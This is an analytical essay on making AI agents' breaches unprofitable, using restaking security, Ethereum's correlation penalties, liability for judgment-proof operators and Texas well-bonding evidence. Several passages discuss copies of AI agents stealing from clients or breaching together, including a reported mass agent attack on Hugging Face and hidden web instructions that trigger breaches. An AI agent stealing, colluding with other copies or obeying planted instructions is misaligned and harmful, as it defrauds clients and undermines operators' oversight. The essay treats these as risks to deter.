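Checking every combination in a large network is impractical, but EigenLayer, the best-known restaking network, proposed a simpler test. For each service a validator secures, the test divides the possible gain from an attack by the fraction of stake the attack requires, then multiplies the result by the validator's share of the stake behind that service. The network is secure if no validator's total across its services exceeds its stake. For example, if an attacker could gain $1 million from a service by controlling a third of its stake, a validator with 10% of that stake would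 need $300,000 for that service alone to pass the test.

A network that only just meets the condition is fragile. Suppose two validators have staked $1,000 and $99,000 behind a service worth $100,000, and an attack needs both of them. They gain nothing by attacking, because they would also lose $100,000. If a software error wipes out the smaller stake, which is 1% of the total, the other validator controls the service alone. It can then profit by taking the $100,000 and forfeiting its own $99,000, which is all the stake that remains.

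A safety margin limits the damage. Let γ be the margin by which attackers' combined stake must exceed their gain, so that γ = 0.1 means at least 10% more. Suppose an accident destroys an amount D, and validators with a combined stake B then find it profitable to attack. Their gain is more than B. Before the accident, B + D was at least (1 + γ) times that gain, so B + D is more than (1 + γ)B, and B must be less than D/γ. The total loss is therefore less than

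D(1 + 1/γ).

With a 10% margin, the loss is at most 11 times the size of the initial accident, and with a 100% margin, at most twice. These limits hold even if each attack makes another one profitable, because Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that any such cascade is equivalent to one large attack. They also prove that no smaller bound is possible in general.

A service can't make itself safe just by attracting plenty of stake. In another example, each of three services is worth one unit, and each of three validators has one unit of stake and serves two of the services. One service is secured by two validators, whose combined stake is twice its value. If the third validator disappears, the other two can attack all three services, gaining three units and losing two. Likewise, a shop owner can't rely on a stake worth twice her order if the same stake also covers other customers.

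It is doubtful whether cascades threaten Ethereum itself. *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking* (2026) argues that restaked deposits are too small a share of all staked ether to do so, since attacking Ethereum would take more than a third. But *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a usable model of how far a bug in one service could spread, because the model would have to account for shared operators, simultaneous slashing and borrowed money.

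### EigenLayer's move to reserved stakes

EigenLayer originally let every service that an operator joined slash the operator's entire stake. Eigen Labs' *Introducing the EigenLayer Security Model* explains why the developers abandoned this design. A mistake by one service could wipe out stake that others relied on, so no service knew how much would be left when it needed to impose a penalty. The network also needed a committee that could veto slashings, and it could admit only services the committee was willing to oversee.

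Under the new rule, each part of an operator's stake can be slashed for only one set of tasks at a time, and the allocations can't add up to more than 100% of the stake. An operator with 100 ether might reserve 10 for one set of tasks and 20 for another. The rule took effect on April 17, 2025, according to EigenLayer's *ELIP-002*. An operator that withdraws an allocation remains liable for another 14 days, so it can't escape slashing by withdrawing right after it misbehaves.

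Services can still count an operator's total stake. In Eigen Labs' example, three operators have 300 ether in total but have reserved only 30 for one service, which accepts results by majority vote. If votes are weighted by total stake, an attacker needs about 301 ether but can't lose any of it. Weighting them by reserved stake means the attacker needs only 30.1 ether, all of which it can lose. Requiring a majority of both forces the attacker to raise 301 ether and risk 30.1. Bar-Zur and Eyal object that this adds little protection, because an attacker can borrow the part that isn't at risk.

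Models of restaking generally assume that attackers always forfeit their stake. If they do, reserving a separate stake for each possible theft costs a single operator nothing extra, since 1,000 possible thefts of $500 require $500,000 whether the stakes are shared or separate. But if each breach by an AI agent has a 1% chance of being proved, each theft requires a $50,000 stake, and EigenLayer's solution of separate stakes would bring the total back to $50 million.

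Bar-Zur and Eyal propose a compromise called elastic restaking. A validator with $100,000 might allocate $60,000 to each of three services. If one service slashes its $60,000, the remaining $40,000 backs both of the others. If the validator attacks all three, it loses $100,000, not the $180,000 it allocated. In their calculations, partial sharing often withstands attacks and faulty services better than full sharing. They also find cases where a combined network is more robust than two separate networks with the same total stake.

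### Caps, top-ups and suspension

A marketplace could limit how much copies stand to gain by breaching against a shared stake by capping the number of jobs they have open at once. If each breach has a 1% chance of being proved, independently of the others, a $100,000 stake can deter breaches on up to 159 open jobs worth $500 each. That number falls to two if the breaches would all be proved together or not at all. A marketplace that doesn't know how closely proof of one breach is linked to proof of the others should therefore set the cap well below 159.

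To enforce the cap, the holder of the stake has to know about every job. It could register each job and refuse new ones once the cap is reached, and clients could treat unregistered jobs as having no stake behind them. Limiting each agent separately isn't enough, because many copies can reach their limits at once. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes budget ceilings that depend on an agent's tier, and suggests that agents could forfeit deposits of computing resources if they lose their tier or break a contract. It leaves the detailed design of enforcement to later work.

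*AgentBank* (Xiang et al., 2026) describes a blockchain banking system in which agents draw on pooled funds under spending limits that their owners set. The limits restrict how much a thief can take with an agent's stolen key. They protect clients less well from a dishonest owner, who could raise the limits.

An operator that wants more open jobs could add to its stake. Once the group is large, each extra $500 job requires roughly another $500 of stake, if proving one breach doesn't change the chance of proving another. The operator must deposit the money before the job begins and leave it there until a breach would have come to light. EigenLayer's 14-day withdrawal delay is meant to keep the stake in place that long.

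Suspension allows the same stake to cover many more jobs over time. If the marketplace detects each proved breach immediately and stops every copy, a $50,000 stake deters any number of copies from breaching one after another, because each breach gains the operator $500 but carries a 1% risk of losing the stake and any chance to continue. If proof takes a day, the stake must cover every breach that could happen that day. With a $100,000 stake and a cap of 159 open jobs, the operator could safely complete thousands of jobs in succession.

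Requiring the operator to refill the stake can't replace suspension, because an operator with 900 open jobs that could yield $450,000 has little reason to deposit another $100,000. Suspension can't recover money that copies already hold, so the marketplace would also need some control over payments, such as approving each one.

Stopping every copy harms honest clients, since one false verdict could interrupt a thousand jobs. Polkadot's designers faced a similar problem with nominators. After a penalty, the network temporarily ignores some of a nominator's remaining stake when it selects validators, until the nominator reconsiders whom to back. Burdges and colleagues decided against ignoring all of it, because widespread penalties could then remove so much stake that an attacker controlled more than a third of the rest. They suggest ignoring stake equal to one or two times the amount slashed.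 A marketplace could likewise stop giving the copies new jobs at once but let them finish open jobs that pass an additional check.

An operator might try to avoid a cap by dividing its copies among several names. In the worked example, this would raise the total stake from $500,000 for one group of 1,000 copies to about $790,000 for ten groups of 100, or about $79,000 per group. But under other penalty rules, splitting can reduce the penalty. In an example from *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025), a validator with 1.5 units of stake puts 0.1 under a second name and attacks with the other 1.4. Its penalty falls from about 1.40 units to 1.36, and its fellow attackers pay more.

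## Larger penalties when many copies fail together

A shared stake deters less as more copies breach together, because the operator can lose it only once. Ethereum's correlation penalty has the opposite effect because each validator loses more when more validators commit violations at about the same time.

### Ethereum's correlation penalty

Let B be a slashed validator's balance, X the total balance slashed in the surrounding 36 days or so, and T the total staked. The validator loses the smaller of B and

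3BX/T.

The network applies this penalty 18 days after the slashing, so X covers the 18 days before the slashing and the 18 days after it (Edgington, 2026, *Slashing*). The multiplier of 3 means that validators lose everything once X reaches a third of the total, the share needed to finalise two conflicting versions of the ledger.

| Share of all stake slashed | Penalty on 32 ether today | Penalty before May 2025 |
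|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 9 |
| One third | 32 | 32 |

The last two columns differ because the network used to round the penalty down to a whole number of ether. The Pectra upgrade ended this rounding on May 7, 2025. It also cut the initial penalty, which every slashed validator pays at once, to 1/4,096 of the validator's balance, according to Ethereum's *Electra* specification. For a balance of 32 ether, that is about 0.008 ether, compared with 1 ether under the previous rules, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. The validator also pays for about 36 days of missed votes, or roughly 0.05 ether at July 2026 staking levels.

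An isolated fault therefore costs very little. Even if the network slashed 100 validators together, the correlation penalty would take less than 0.01 ether from each. But a group's total loss grows with the square of its size. If validators with 10% of all stake commit violations together, each loses 30% of its balance, for a total of 3% of all staked ether. If the group is twice as large, each loses 60%, and the total loss is four times as high.

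Dividing a stake among several validators doesn't reduce this penalty if they all fail together. Modali and Natale (2025), in *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade*, calculate a correlation penalty of about 0.37 ether for a single validator with 2,048 ether. Sixty-four validators with 32 ether each would lose the same amount in total.

mike and barnabé (2023), in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, proposed replacing the formula with 9BX²/T². Validators would still lose everything at one third, but a 32-ether validator would lose only 2.9 ether at 10% and 0.03 at 1%. This would be gentler on medium-sized accidents, but Pectra kept the original formula.

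### Accident or attack

There are two arguments for the correlation penalty. One is that an isolated violation is probably an accident, while many at once may be an attack. The other is that simultaneous violations do more harm, since the ledger can split when a third of all votes conflict but not when only a few do.

The argument about intent is much weaker for copies of one model, because it assumes that agents make mistakes independently. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of breaching by mistake in a given week, about ten will do so. The chance that all 1,000 will is practically zero, so if they all breach, it was almost certainly deliberate.

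Now suppose the agents are copies with a shared flaw that something triggers in one week out of 1,000, while a coordinated attack happens in one week out of 10,000. Either event makes all 1,000 agents breach. So when they all breach, the cause is ten times as likely to be an accident as an attack.

Large groups of agents sometimes commit breaches together. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. A marketplace cannot determine from the number of breaches alone whether the cause was a shared flaw, an operator's plan or coordination among the agents.

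The argument about harm holds regardless of intent, but only for some kinds of breach. If 1,000 agents flood the same wholesaler with false orders, the wholesaler may collapse, although it could have coped with the same orders spread over a year. If 1,000 agents each steal $500 from a different customer, the total harm is roughly 1,000 times the harm of one theft, and an ordinary penalty for each theft already reflects that.

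### Buterin's data on joint failures

A correlation penalty could also encourage operators to make their systems less alike. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* (Buterin, 2024) argued that penalties for rare attacks might not be enough to do this, and proposed a similar penalty for ordinary missed votes. Buterin expected large operators' validators to fail together more often because many of them share a computer or internet connection.

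To test this, he used public data that assign validators to known clusters, such as the exchange Coinbase, the staking service Lido and Buterin himself. He counted a joint failure whenever two validators in the same cluster were due to vote in the same 12-second slot and both failed to vote. Four validators in a cluster missing the same vote therefore counted as six joint failures, one for each pair.

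He then used three methods to estimate how many joint failures would have happened by chance. He also separated first misses, where a validator had cast its previous vote correctly, from repeated misses, where it had missed the previous vote too. The table gives the number of joint failures in millions.

| Basis for the expected number | First misses, expected | First misses, actual | Repeated misses, expected | Repeated misses, actual |
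|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the same slot | 8.6 | 15.5 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Failure rate across the network | 0.9 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Random validators with similar failure rates | 8.4 | 14.9 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The last row is the most convincing, although it uses a smaller dataset, because the other two methods don't allow for some operators being less reliable than others, so general unreliability can look like correlation. In the last row, joint failures were 78% more common than expected for first misses, but only 7% more common for repeated misses. Validators with the same owner clearly tend to drop out at the same moment, but the evidence that they share longer outages is much weaker. Buterin called the research preliminary and asked others to replicate it.

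Buterin's proposed penalty would multiply the usual charge for a missed vote by the number of misses in that slot divided by the average over the previous 32 slots, up to a maximum of four. A large operator whose validators all fail together would raise the number of misses, and so its own penalty. In his simulation, small operators paid about 1.4 times as much as large ones under the existing charge. He wrote that his proposal reduced this ratio to about 1.3, but his figures imply a fall only from 1.42 to 1.40. When he also counted late votes as missed, the proposal reduced the ratio from 1.17 to 1.10.

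### EIP-7716

The proposal became *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024), a draft change to Ethereum. Its authors rewrote it in 2026 after finding that the first version would have added at most a few percent to the cost of an outage, however large or long.

The new version compares the stake offline in each slot with a moving average that takes about a week to adjust. If an extra 10% of stake goes offline, the main penalty for a missed vote rises to about 78 times its normal level, and at one third it reaches its maximum of 256 times. A validator offline for a day in a 10% outage would lose about 3.6 weeks of rewards, compared with about one day's rewards if it failed alone.

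The multiple falls as other validators recover, so an operator who takes three days to fix the same problem would lose only about four weeks of rewards. This protects small operators, who tend to take longer to make repairs. But a validator that is offline for six hours during someone else's 40% outage would lose about three weeks of rewards, because the network can't detect that the two failures were unrelated.

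dapplion and colleagues also applied the new rule to past outages. Three of them involved particular client programs, the software that validators run to take part in the network.

| Outage | Largest share of stake offline | Cost compared with existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Besu, January 2024 | 12.4% | 3.4 times |
| Nethermind, January 2024 | 18.8% | 14 times |
| Prysm, December 2025 | 29.8% | 45 times |

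Ethereum hasn't adopted the proposal. In September 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) gave it an average grade of 0.83 out of 4 and recommended leaving it out of the next planned upgrade, Hegotá. The stated reasons were that it would complicate the penalty rules and wasn't a priority for an upgrade the developers wanted to keep small. By November 18, the official list of proposals for Hegotá, *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), showed it as declined.

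### A bug in one widely used program

The client outages took validators offline, which isn't a slashable offence. A bug that made them sign conflicting votes could cause mass slashing, as Ron, He and Monperrus (2024) describe in *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks*. If 20% of all stake ran the faulty program, every affected validator would lose 60% of its balance. At one third or more, they would all lose everything, even though none of their operators had planned an attack or written the program.

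The threat of larger penalties gives operators a reason to choose a less popular client program, but it hasn't produced an even mix. Ron and colleagues describe the distribution of client programs as heavily skewed, and the Prysm outage took nearly 30% of stake offline more than five years after proof of stake began. Operators may think the risk is too remote to justify switching.

Ron and colleagues therefore propose paying operators extra to run less popular programs. They tested this with 12 simulated validators that always chose the most profitable of three programs. One program began with 70% of the validators, but within several hundred blocks each program had about a third. However, the three were versions of the same program and the validators could switch between them freely, whereas real operators have to learn and maintain a new system.

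An operator could also claim the reward without switching, so the system requires proof of which program the operator runs. A zero-knowledge proof for one small part of the program took 59 seconds to produce, nearly five times the interval between blocks. Secure hardware could attest to another part in 80 milliseconds, but checking the attestation on the blockchain used about 19 times as much paid computation as checking the zero-knowledge proof.

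### Applying the rule to agents

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 agents, each with its own $5,000 stake. Each agent can gain $500 by breaching, and every breach is proven. Ethereum's formula would take only $1.50 from an agent that breached alone, leaving it with a profit of $498.50. Ethereum can keep the penalty for isolated violations small because one validator gains little by signing two conflicting votes, but a single AI agent can steal a customer's money.

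The marketplace therefore needs a minimum forfeiture, say $600, to make a lone theft unprofitable. It also has to choose three things:

- **The group.** This determines whose breaches count together. Suppose the marketplace counts all breaches by agents belonging to the same company.
- **The time window.** With a window of one week, an operator could steal with 100 copies a week for ten weeks and never pay more than the minimum. A longer window prevents this but keeps stakes locked up for longer and counts more unrelated accidents together. The date of the breach should decide which window it falls in, because copies that breach within minutes of each other may come to light weeks apart.
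- **The multiplier.** Ethereum uses 3 because an attacker needs a third of the stake. If breaches by 10% of agents would overwhelm the marketplace, the multiplier should be 10.

If n agents in a group breach within the window, each of them forfeits $5n (10 × $5,000 × n/10,000), with a minimum of $600 and a maximum of $5,000.

| Agents that breach together | Forfeiture per agent | Total forfeiture | Total gain |
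|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $600 | $500 |
| 100 | $600 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| 200 | $1,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 500 | $2,500 | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 million | $500,000 |

The $600 minimum is enough to deter ordinary theft by any number of copies, since each copy has its own stake. Larger penalties are useful only if simultaneous breaches cause extra harm or bring the operator extra profit, for example by letting its agents manipulate a price together.

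### Splitting companies and grouping by model

An operator with 1,000 agents could divide them among ten companies. If all the agents breached, the marketplace would count ten groups of 100, and each agent would forfeit only the $600 minimum. The operator would lose $600,000 in total instead of $5 million. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to find out who owns each company and treat companies with the same owner as one operator.

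Grouping agents by the model they run would also stop the operator from escaping this way, unless it used several models. But it would increase the penalties on unrelated operators whose agents run the same model. Ethereum counts everyone together, which makes splitting pointless but raises penalties for even more unrelated operators. The table shows what each agent forfeits if the operator's 1,000 agents breach in the same week as two agents from unrelated operators.

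| Agents counted together | Each agent of the split operator | Unrelated agent, same model | Unrelated agent, different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Same model | $5,000 | $5,000 | $600 |
| Whole marketplace | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

If the marketplace counted all breaches together, it could subtract the normal weekly number, much as EIP-7716 subtracts the usual amount of offline stake. This would keep penalties low in ordinary weeks, but an unrelated operator whose agent made a mistake in a week with many breaches would still face a higher penalty.

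Grouping by model also requires the marketplace to know which model each agent runs. Operators would have a reason to lie, and proving which model is running is likely to be harder than proving which client program is running, because a large model takes far more computation than the small functions Ron and colleagues tested. The marketplace would also have to decide whether a customised version counts as the same model. Models with different names may share a flaw, and copies of the same model may behave differently because of their instructions.

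A 2026 reply to Buterin's post criticises all such rules for relying on an observable sign of shared risk, so that they penalise some operators who don't share the risk and miss others who have disguised it. Another operator replied that disguising it is expensive, because a large operator has to give up some of the savings of running everything the same way. That expense is less of a deterrent to an AI operator that can disguise shared risk just by registering more companies.

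### Who should pay for a shared flaw

The main objection to grouping by model is that it punishes operators for a developer's mistake. Suppose 1,000 unrelated operators each run one agent on the same model, and a fake wholesaler fools all the agents in the same week. Each operator forfeits $5,000 instead of $600, although none could have inspected the model for the flaw.

One answer is that they could have chosen a different model. A marketplace where agents run many models is less likely to suffer a mass failure, and the penalty gives operators a reason to contribute to that variety, though the reason may be small. If a popular model has a 1% chance each year of failing in this way, its operator can expect to forfeit an average of $50 a year. With a rare model that has the same chance of failure, the figure is $6. Saving $44 a year wouldn't justify switching to a model that made one extra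 $600 mistake every ten years, which would cost an average of $60 a year.

The penalty also favours large operators, who can afford to use several models. An operator with 1,000 agents divided equally among ten models would forfeit $60,000 if one model failed, compared with $5 million if all 1,000 ran that model. A small operator with one agent can choose a rare model but can't spread its risk. One reply to Buterin raised the same concern about validators, because professional operators can afford several client programs and switch quickly between them. Buterin argued that maintaining separate systems would raise large operators' costs and so make small ones more competitive. That may be true of computers and internet connections, but switching between AI models could be much cheaper if they have similar interfaces.

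Correlation penalties also make sabotage more damaging. Someone who hides malicious instructions on a popular website could make 1,000 copies breach at once and cost their operators $5 million. Burning the forfeited money prevents the saboteur from collecting it, but a competitor would still benefit from ruining its rivals. Another participant in the discussion of Buterin's post replied that such weaknesses are hard to find among independent validators and that large penalties encourage operators to fix them. Both points are weaker for AI agents, because attackers already know how to hide instructions in web pages, and the developer may be the only one who can fix the model.

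The marketplace could instead charge the developer for the part of the penalty that results from the shared flaw. In the fake-wholesaler example, each operator would pay the $600 minimum and the developer would pay the other $4,400 per agent, or $4.4 million in total. The developer can test the model and correct it for everyone, so the penalty would fall on the party best able to prevent the failure. The developer could recover some of the expected cost by raising prices, so operators would pay more for a model that was likely to fail.

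But the developer doesn't control what operators do with the model. An operator could deliberately steal $500,000 with 1,000 copies, forfeit $600,000 and leave the developer owing $4.4 million. A competitor of the developer might think this worth the net cost of $100,000. The marketplace could charge the developer only when copies fail across many unrelated operators, since a flaw in the model should affect them all. But the competitor could then register 1,000 companies that appear unrelated, so the marketplace would still need to know who owns them.

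The developer would also have to agree to the arrangement and post its own stake. A company that sells access to its model might accept this in exchange for more business. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may earn nothing from its use and has little reason to guarantee strangers' agents. For those models, the marketplace would have to charge the operators or bear the extra losses itself.

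## Agents and operators with too few assets to lose

The penalties described so far work only if someone can pay them. Many small operators couldn't post a $40,000 stake to handle a $10,000 order, and winning a lawsuit against an operator with an empty bank account gets the client nothing.

### Losses that fall on someone else

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few reachable assets to pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have.

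Suppose an operator has $50,000 and runs an agent that manages clients' databases. Each year the agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $10,000. The operator can't lose more than $50,000, so its own expected loss is only $500.

This makes the operator less careful. If extra checks cost $2,000 a year and halve the risk, they prevent $5,000 of expected harm and are worth having. But they save the operator only $250, so it has no financial reason to run them. It would need $400,000 in assets for the checks to pay for themselves.

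The operator also takes on work that it should turn down. Suppose the agent earns a profit of $3,000 a year before any liability. Even with the checks, it costs society $7,000 a year: $2,000 for the checks and $5,000 in expected harm. The operator still runs it, without the checks, and expects to keep $2,500 a year after liability. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

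These figures assume strict liability, under which the operator owes damages whenever its agent causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it owes nothing if it took reasonable precautions. For an operator with $200,000, running the checks would then remove the whole $500 expected loss instead of half of it, which would make them worthwhile. An operator with $50,000 would still not run them. Shavell shows that negligence generally produces more care from parties with limited assets, but MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can produce more care when precautions require money and not just effort.

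Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, say that earlier writers did not clearly distinguish being unable to pay from being hard to catch. A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, which is why the required stake rises as the probability of forfeiture falls. But it has no effect on an operator that already stands to lose everything. If the operator with $50,000 can gain $10,000 from a theft, deterring it requires penalizing at least one theft in five. If it can gain $60,000, even certain detection won't deter it.

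### Thin companies and simultaneous failures

An operator can be judgment-proof without being poor. Suppose it has $2 million and runs 20 of the database agents in a single company. If one agent causes $1 million of damage, the company can pay. The checks are therefore worth $5,000 a year per agent to the operator, so it runs them.

Now suppose the operator puts each agent in its own company with $5,000 in the bank. A company's owners normally aren't liable for its debts, so one agent's failure costs the operator at most $5,000, and the checks reduce its expected liability by only $25 a year per agent. Dropping the checks saves the operator $40,000 a year and adds $500 to its expected liability, while the expected harm to clients rises by $100,000.

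Companies with few assets are easy to set up. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states typically required no minimum capital to form a company, and that some had abolished minimums of $1,000 or less. Courts can sometimes make the owners pay (called "piercing the corporate veil"), but a client has to sue and persuade a judge that the case justifies it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's proposal to put AI agents into registered companies has the same weakness, because a court can confiscate little from a company with few resources.

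An operator that could easily pay for any single agent's failure may have far too little to pay for all its copies failing together. Copying can therefore make even the undivided $2 million company judgment-proof. If its 20 agents are copies with a shared flaw, there may be a 1% chance that they all fail together and cause $20 million of damage. The checks would cost $40,000 and prevent $100,000 of expected harm. But the company can lose only $2 million, so the checks would reduce its own expected loss by just $10,000, and it doesn't run them.

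### What a posted stake can protect

A stake sets aside money that a court might otherwise never recover. By the time a client wins a lawsuit, a company with few assets may have paid its cash to its owner or spent it on other debts. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer, said "If the money is gone, the money is gone" about the same problem with oilfield pollution, in an interview quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

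If a client has only a one-in-five chance of finding the $50,000 that the first operator has today, a judgment costs the operator $10,000 on average. If a third party holds the money from the start, a judgment costs the operator the full $50,000. A compulsory stake of $50,000 per agent changes even more for the owner of the thin companies, because it puts at risk ten times as much money as each company held.

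A stake protects clients only up to its size. With a $50,000 stake, a client who lost $1 million would be left $950,000 short, and the checks would be worth only $250 to the operator, far less than they cost. A $400,000 stake would be enough to get the operator to run them, but the client would still be $600,000 short.

Even a stake that large gives the operator no reason to contain an accident once the damage reaches $400,000, because the operator has already lost the stake. An operator with no other assets gains nothing by spending another $10,000 to keep the damage from growing to $1 million.

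### Minimum assets and the people they exclude

The law could let an operator run agents only if it has enough money to pay for the harm they might cause. A $1 million minimum would make the database operator pay the full cost of a failure. But it would also exclude operators whose agents do more good than harm.

Suppose an agent is worth $12,000 a year to an operator that has $50,000 in assets. Without the checks, the agent's expected harm is $10,000 a year, so it is worth running. The operator could pay for the expected harm every year but couldn't meet a $1 million minimum asset requirement. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude some companies that would gladly pay the $100,000.

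Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, works out how much people should be required to own before they may take part in a risky activity. In the model, people differ in their assets and in how much they gain from the activity, and the state can observe only their assets. The best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. Someone whose assets fall just short of the possible harm already bears almost the full cost of an accident, so they will take part only if the activity is nearly worthwhile for society. Excluding such people would prevent very little harm and lose many useful activities.

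The best minimum asset requirement is sometimes zero, because a minimum helps only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when people take no care. If database agents were worth an average of $12,000 a year to people at every level of wealth, the $10,000 of expected harm wouldn't justify excluding anyone.

The model treats each person's assets as fixed, so a minimum asset requirement can exclude people but can't make those who remain more careful. Shavell notes that in practice firms can raise money and sometimes shield it from claims, and that this is a reason for a higher minimum. The owner of the 20 thinly capitalized companies could meet a higher requirement by putting the $2 million back where clients can claim it, but a student with a good agent and $500 couldn't meet it.

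### Compulsory insurance

Insurance lets a poor operator pay for the expected harm without owning $1 million. But few judgment-proof operators would buy it voluntarily. For the operator with $50,000, 95% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses its clients would otherwise bear.

If the law requires full cover and insurers charge the expected loss, the premium is $10,000 a year without the checks and $5,000 with them. The operator now saves $5,000 in premiums by spending $2,000 on checks. It also stops running an agent that earns only $3,000, but it can keep running one worth $12,000, which the $1 million minimum would have prevented.

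Shavell compares a minimum asset requirement with compulsory insurance in an example, converted here to dollars. An activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, whatever precautions people take. A third of people would gain $15,000 from it and the rest would gain $5,000. The expected harm is $10,000, so only those who would gain $15,000 should take part. Requiring $50,000 in assets deters people with that much who would gain only $5,000, because they expect to lose at least $5,000. But it excludes everyone with less, including people who would gain $15,000. Full insurance costs $10,000, which deters people who would gain $5,000 and admits anyone else who can afford the premium.

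The advantage depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, since full cover at a fixed premium removes their reason to run the checks. Even partial cover can make customers less careful, because paying the premium leaves them with less to lose.

In another of Shavell's examples, a person with $50,000 can spend $2,490 on a precaution that cuts the chance of causing $100,000 of harm from 15% to 10%. The precaution is just worthwhile because it reduces the person's expected loss by $2,500. If the law makes them buy insurance for about $3,700, they have roughly $46,300 left to lose, so the precaution saves them only about $2,320 and they stop taking it. A minimum asset requirement would have worked better here.

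An insurer of AI agents can require a spending limit or a tested backup system and confirm that the operator has installed it. Checking whether someone reads the agent's output carefully before approving it is harder. Hu and Chen's proposal to give insurers access to an agent's private logs would help, if the logs are complete.

Compulsory cover is also easier to justify when an agent harms strangers than when it harms customers. Shavell argues that requirements tend to do more harm than good if a firm's only victims are its own customers, because customers can factor the risk into what they pay. A shop owner who knows that an agent has no stake or insurance can refuse to hire it, but a company whose computers the agent breaks into has no such choice. The shop owner is less protected if she can't judge the risk or see the operator's assets.

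### Guarantors, owners and developers

A surety can also supply money that the operator lacks, but it couldn't recover more than $50,000 from the database operator unless the owners had guaranteed the debt. It would therefore charge almost as much as an insurer, ask for collateral or refuse to issue the bond. A refusal protects clients from a reckless operator, but the surety may also refuse a careful operator that has no money or track record.

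Alternatively, the law could make a richer party liable, such as the operator behind a company with few assets or the developer of the model. Employers' liability for their employees works this way. Shavell argues that this kind of liability reduces risk to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control the party that causes the harm.

The owner of the 20 thin companies fits this description well, because the same person decides whether to run the checks. A developer fits it only for some failures. It can test a model for a tendency to delete data and correct the fault for every customer, but it may not know that one operator has given the agent access to hospital records that have no backup. Shavell notes that if the richer party can't observe the other's precautions, making the richer party liable doesn't directly improve those precautions. The richer party may also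 respond by reducing its own capital, for example by moving the risky business into a separate company.

Regulators could instead require the checks. This doesn't depend on anyone's assets, but the regulator has to know which checks are worth having. An operator that complies may also still run agents whose expected harm exceeds their value. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, although Shavell points out that imprisonment is costly for society.

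### The Texas bonding reform

Oil and gas companies often become judgment-proof just when they have to pay to plug their wells. An exhausted well earns nothing, but its operator still has to plug it to prevent leaks. If the company goes bankrupt first, the well is orphaned and someone else has to pay. In 2001 Texas passed a law extending its limited bonding rules to all operators.

A rule change required drilling companies to buy cover from private firms for damage beyond their own means. According to the American Economic Association, the premium depended on a company's safety history and its ability to pay environmental costs. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to measure how much bankruptcy protection had affected the industry.

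Texas required each company to comply with the rule when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the industry, had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose to comply later. For most of that year, Boomhower could therefore compare companies that already had bonds with similar companies that didn't need them yet.

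About 10% of companies would normally have left the industry at renewal. The requirement raised that share by roughly five to seven percentage points. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives a separate estimate for companies that were producing before 1997. The table shows the share that left in each 12-month period from March.

| Companies by output | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
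|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The smallest companies had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year in 2010 dollars. The largest fifth each took in more than $1 million, and the rule had almost no effect on whether they stayed. Some of the companies that left in 2002 might have closed in 2003 anyway, which could help explain the low figures for 2003.

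Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of companies once they had to hold a bond. Boomhower repeated the comparison for the three years before and the three years after, when renewing a licence brought no new requirement, and found no measurable effect.

Most of the small companies' production continued under different owners. The smallest 60% of companies transferred 15.6% of their leases to unrelated companies in the year of the change, compared with 9% a year in the surrounding years. For their most productive leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Boomhower found that most of the production went to larger companies with better environmental records. The production that stopped was expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth.

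Environmental harm fell sharply. Companies that left the industry before the rule took full effect abandoned about 0.08 wells per lease, and those that left afterwards abandoned about 0.025. The number of wells orphaned each month fell from about 16 to three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23% per lease. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69% per active drilling rig.

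Boomhower also used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, in case national changes, such as in oil prices, explained the results. The estimates for company exits and orphaned wells were similar, but the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51%.

The evidence is strongest for exits and output, because the renewal dates create a comparison within Texas. The figures for violations and blowouts mainly compare the years before and after June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, although no company needed a bond under it until later. Companies may have improved their records early to get cheaper bonds, but something else could have changed around then. Boomhower checked the other Texas oil and gas rules introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found that most were procedural. The blowout records also couldn't be matched reliably to individual companies, so they don't show whether the companies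 that had to buy bonds became safer.

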